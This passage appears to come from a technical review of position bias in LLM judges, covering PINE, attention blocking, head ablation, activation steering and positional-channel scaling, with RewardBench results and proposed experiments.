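Suppose the two answers, *a* and *b*, have 300 tokens each and together occupy positions 301 to 900. If a verdict token matches *a* better than *b*, PINE treats *a* as occupying positions 601 to 900, whichever answer came first. PINE averages the match over an answer's tokens because Wang and colleagues found that summing it replaced the position bias with a length bias.

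None of these steps uses the original order of the answers. If the representations entering a layer don't depend on that order, those leaving it don't either. The initial representations depend only on the tokens themselves, so by induction the verdict cannot depend on the order.

The proof for PINE covers moving an answer together with its label. In the usual swap test, the labels stay in place and the answers switch, so a different answer is marked "Assistant A". A judge running PINE could still prefer one label to the other.

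Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "fixed orders" column averages the judge's accuracy when the better answer is always first and when it is always second.

| Judge | All pairs, random order | All pairs, PINE | Reasoning, random order | Reasoning, fixed orders | Reasoning, PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
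| Llama-3 70B | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 50.3 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 53.1 | 58.2 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 72.8 | 74.8 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 72.8 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 81.1 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.4 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

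Compared with random order, PINE improved eight of the nine judges on the full set and all nine on reasoning, where the gains ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exception on the full set, Qwen-1.5 72B, was poorly trained, because it was no more accurate than the 32B model even before PINE was applied.

The random-order scores are a questionable baseline, however. Accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, but four judges did worse on reasoning in random order than in either fixed order. Qwen-1.5 32B, for example, scored 66.8% in random order but 78.3% and 73.6% in the fixed orders, a gap too large to be due to chance. Compared with the fixed-order average, PINE barely improved Llama-3 8B's accuracy on reasoning and lowered Qwen-1.5 72B's by nearly seven points, but it still raised the accuracy of five judges by more than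 four points.

PINE also made some judges less accurate on difficult chat pairs and safety pairs. Wang and colleagues inspected the errors and found judges answering the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or giving verdicts in the wrong format. One likely contributor, identified in *RoToR* (2025), is that such methods give a model positions unlike those it saw in training.

### Why removing the bias doesn't explain it

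PINE's success doesn't show why a judge prefers one slot. Order can affect the verdict only through the attention mask or the position encoding, and PINE removes it from both. This would eliminate a slot preference whether it was learned from data or built into the architecture.

*Set-LLM* (2025) has the same limitation. It replaces the causal mask and the usual positional encoding with versions that ignore the order of items in a set, then trains the model to work with them. It also cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the order of its input from a causal mask alone. So if only the positional encoding were removed, a learned preference for one slot could still affect the verdict.

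Accuracy is even weaker evidence about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared PINE with an older method that also makes the order of the answers irrelevant, by blocking attention between them and giving both the same positions. On reasoning pairs, Llama-3 8B was 56.5% accurate with the older method and 73.4% accurate with PINE. Order dependence can't explain this 17-point difference, since neither method leaves any. PINE probably does better because it lets the answers attend to each other.

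Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar tradeoff in three small models that read images and text. Shared positions and blocked attention made the models' choices nearly independent of order but lowered average accuracy, and the researchers had to retrain the attention layers to recover it. They attribute order sensitivity mainly to positional encoding and the causal mask, and to a lesser extent to numerical precision. Because of rounding, a computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, so a model proven to be invariant to order may not be exactly invariant in practice.

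Their experiments also show how much labels can add to position bias. When the model LLaVA chose among lettered options, it gave the same answer in every order on only 17.3% of 191 questions about images. This rose to 61.3% when the researchers removed the letters and scored the text of each option. Order still changed the answer on the other 38.7%, so the letters caused only part of the inconsistency.

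### Blocking attention between the answers

A more informative test by Wang and colleagues changes less of the model, stopping the second answer from attending to the first but leaving RoPE unchanged. With this change, Llama-3 8B's results in the 20-document test suggested that causal attention favours early text and RoPE favours late text. If that holds for judges, blocking attention between the answers should shift verdicts towards the second slot.

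On reasoning pairs, Llama-3 8B behaved as predicted. With attention blocked, it was right 43.7% of the time when the better answer came first and 66.7% when it came second. Qwen-1.5 7B did the opposite, scoring 60.7% when the better answer came first and 44.1% when it came second. The next table converts the results for all four parts of RewardBench into the share of verdicts favoring the first answer, assuming that every reply named a winner.

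| Pairs | Llama-3 8B, normal | Llama-3 8B, blocked | Qwen-1.5 7B, normal | Qwen-1.5 7B, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 52.4% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| Difficult chat | 43.3% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 60.7% |
| Safety | 49.7% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 49.3% |
| Reasoning | 57.2% | 38.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% |

Removing attention between the answers shifted verdicts towards the second slot in five of the eight comparisons and towards the first in the other three. The two largest shifts, of 19 and 16 points, went in opposite directions. This attention can therefore affect which slot a judge favours, but it does not always help the first answer. The direction of its effect depends on the model and the task.

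Defenders of the architectural explanation can object that the bias remaining after blocking does not directly measure RoPE's effect, because the causal mask still applies everywhere else in the prompt and tokens after the answers can still attend to both of them.

With the answers in random order, blocking also reduced accuracy on reasoning from 65.3% to 55.9% for Llama and from 59.3% to 51.4% for Qwen, whose result is close to guessing. If judges default to one slot when they can't tell which answer is better, making the comparison harder should make them do so more often. Qwen's preference for the first slot on reasoning pairs could be such a default and have little to do with how RoPE weights the answers.

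### Removing a few attention heads

Mukherjee and Sitaram made a much smaller change. In 41 judges, they removed the output of the attention heads that contributed most to position bias. This reduced the gap due to position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the gap on other benchmarks, by 51%.

The result is evidence against the idea that position bias is spread evenly through a judge. The causal mask and residual connections operate in every layer. If each head added an equal share of the bias, removing 10 heads from a model with 1,024 would reduce it by about 1%. All the heads in a layer start training with random parameters and the same mask, so training must have given some of them a special role.

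But the bias could still originate in a tendency of the architecture that is spread across the model. Suppose the first answer gains a little influence in every layer, and only a few heads carry information about the answers to the verdict. Removing those heads would greatly reduce the bias even though they did not create it, and might also make the judge less sensitive to quality. Between 46% and 67% of the gap remained after the ablation, so other heads, feed-forward networks or a weaker effect throughout the model could also contribute.

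Alam's experiments show why such results need careful controls. Different random sets of heads can have very different effects, so a comparison should include many random sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Damage to the model can also look like reduced bias. Removing one set of heads from Llama-3.1-8B appeared to cut its rate of biased answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of its replies had become impossible to classify. A damaged judge could likewise seem less biased if the experimenter counted only its valid verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram's result is less likely to come from damage alone because it transferred between benchmarks, but measuring accuracy on clear pairs before and after the ablation would be a better test.

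Other interventions in the same judges suggest that attention carries only part of the biased effect. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the effect was indirect, meaning that it passed through later components before reaching the output. More of it went through the feed-forward networks than through attention. These figures do not separate position bias from other biases. Still, the theories of influence described earlier model only attention and residual connections, so they may leave out much of what turns an imbalance between the answers into a preference.

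The researchers also tested how deep in the network a judge's verdict becomes fixed. They ran each pair in both orders and copied the activations at the verdict position from one run into the other, one depth at a time. The copied activations first reversed most verdicts at a median of 58% of the way through the network. A direct readout of the activations did not match the final verdict until about 91%. A judge's choice of slot can therefore be fixed well before its preferred letter can be read directly from its activations.

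It is still unknown what the selected heads attend to. Attention to the marker "Assistant A" would suggest label bias, while attention to the first answer whatever it contains would suggest a slot preference. If the same heads also help models find facts near the start of a long document, that would connect position bias to the serial-position effect. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not report tests of these possibilities.

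Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced the components that judges use when they give a rating. Some heads passed information to the rating position whether the rating was a number or a category, while others were specific to one format. This might explain why one judge can favour different slots under different templates. If a slot preference arose in the format-specific components, it could change with the template even if the judge evaluated the answers the same way. The study did not test slots, so this is only a possibility.

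A bias may also be concentrated in one direction of a model's activations. *One Bias After Another* reduced position bias in reward models by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of examples and taking the difference between the averages as a direction, *p*. If *h* is the activation and *p* has length one, the corrected activation is:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

This removes the part of *h* that lies along *p* and leaves the rest unchanged. Such a simple correction helps, which suggests that the models represent position partly as a single signal, separate from much of their information about quality. A constant preference for one slot could take this form, but the correction doesn't show whether the signal came from training or architecture, because it would work the same way in either case.

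### Changing how a model represents position

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had earlier intervened on the lost-in-the-middle effect itself in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The model did worse when the key was in the middle of the list. They then changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of the requested pair could attend only to one another.

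Accuracy improved wherever the pair was in the list. The model also paid more attention to the pair in layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, and pairs in the middle received almost as much attention as those at the beginning. The early layers must therefore have stored position information in the tokens' representations, which later layers used. This is direct evidence that the mask contributes to the lost-in-the-middle effect in a trained model, and not only through the attention weights of a single layer.

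Yu and colleagues also looked for individual numbers in a token's representation, called channels, that carry this information. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings and searched for channels whose values steadily rose or fell with position. They multiplied one such channel by a factor, usually below 1, when computing the final token's attention. Factors above 1 moved attention towards the beginning of the text, and negative factors moved it towards the end.

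On a longer retrieval test with 140 pairs, this raised Qwen-1.5 7B's average accuracy over all positions from 79.6% to 92.5%, but Llama-2 13B's average fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models such as Qwen-2.5 have almost solved retrieval tests of this kind.

Qwen-1.5 7B was also one of the judges Wang and colleagues tested with PINE, but the two interventions differed, so we can't tell from the results whether the model's retrieval and verdicts depend on the same component. Nobody appears to have scaled a positional channel in a judge and measured its slot preference. Retrieval may also respond more directly to attention than choosing an option does. Increasing attention to the wanted pair improved retrieval in Mistral-7B, whereas Lin and colleagues found that attention did not predict which option a model would choose from a long list.

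### Testing both effects in the same model

The missing experiment would change one component and measure the effect on both lost-in-the-middle accuracy and position bias in the same models. The closest existing result is for Llama-3 8B. Blocking attention between texts in that model revealed a bias towards the later text, both in the document test and on reasoning pairs. Wang and colleagues did not report the matching document test for Qwen-1.5 7B.

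Researchers would first need comparable measures. For retrieval, the useful measure is accuracy at the first position minus accuracy at the last. The drop in accuracy at middle positions matters less because a pair of answers has no middle. For models that almost always find the right document, the probability they give to the correct answer could replace accuracy. For judging, the useful measure is the share of verdicts that favor the first answer minus 50%, measured with the labels in both orders to remove label bias.

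The most useful changes would be small enough to leave the models working:

| Change to the model | If both effects use the same component | If they use different components |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the heads that contribute most to a judge's slot preference | Retrieval also becomes more even between the two ends | Retrieval stays as uneven as before |
| Remove the heads that contribute most to uneven retrieval | The slot preference also shrinks | The slot preference stays the same |
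| Scale a positional channel gradually from 1 to −1 | Retrieval and verdicts shift together | Retrieval shifts but verdicts do not |
| Remove random heads from the same layers | Little change in either | Little change in either |

Suppose a judge picks the first answer 62% of the time and retrieves facts from the start of a text with accuracy 12 percentage points higher than from the end. Suppose also that removing a few attention heads lowers the first answer's share to 56%. If the retrieval gap also falls, to 6 points, the two effects probably depend on some of the same mechanisms. If the gap stays at 12 points, those heads affect only judging. The experimenter would also have to check that the judge still chose the better answer when one was clearly better, since general damage to the model could weaken both effects.

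A further test would be to scale the channel on pairs of poor answers. If the channel changes how much the first answer influences the verdict, scaling it should shift verdicts in opposite directions for good and poor pairs. A shift in the same direction would suggest that the channel directly affects which slot the judge picks.

Even if researchers found a shared component, they would not know why it favours a particular slot. They could investigate by repeating the ablation on two copies of a judge, one tuned to favour the first slot and the other tuned to favour the second. If removing the same heads weakened both preferences, the tuning data would have determined which slot each copy favoured, but through a mechanism the model already had.
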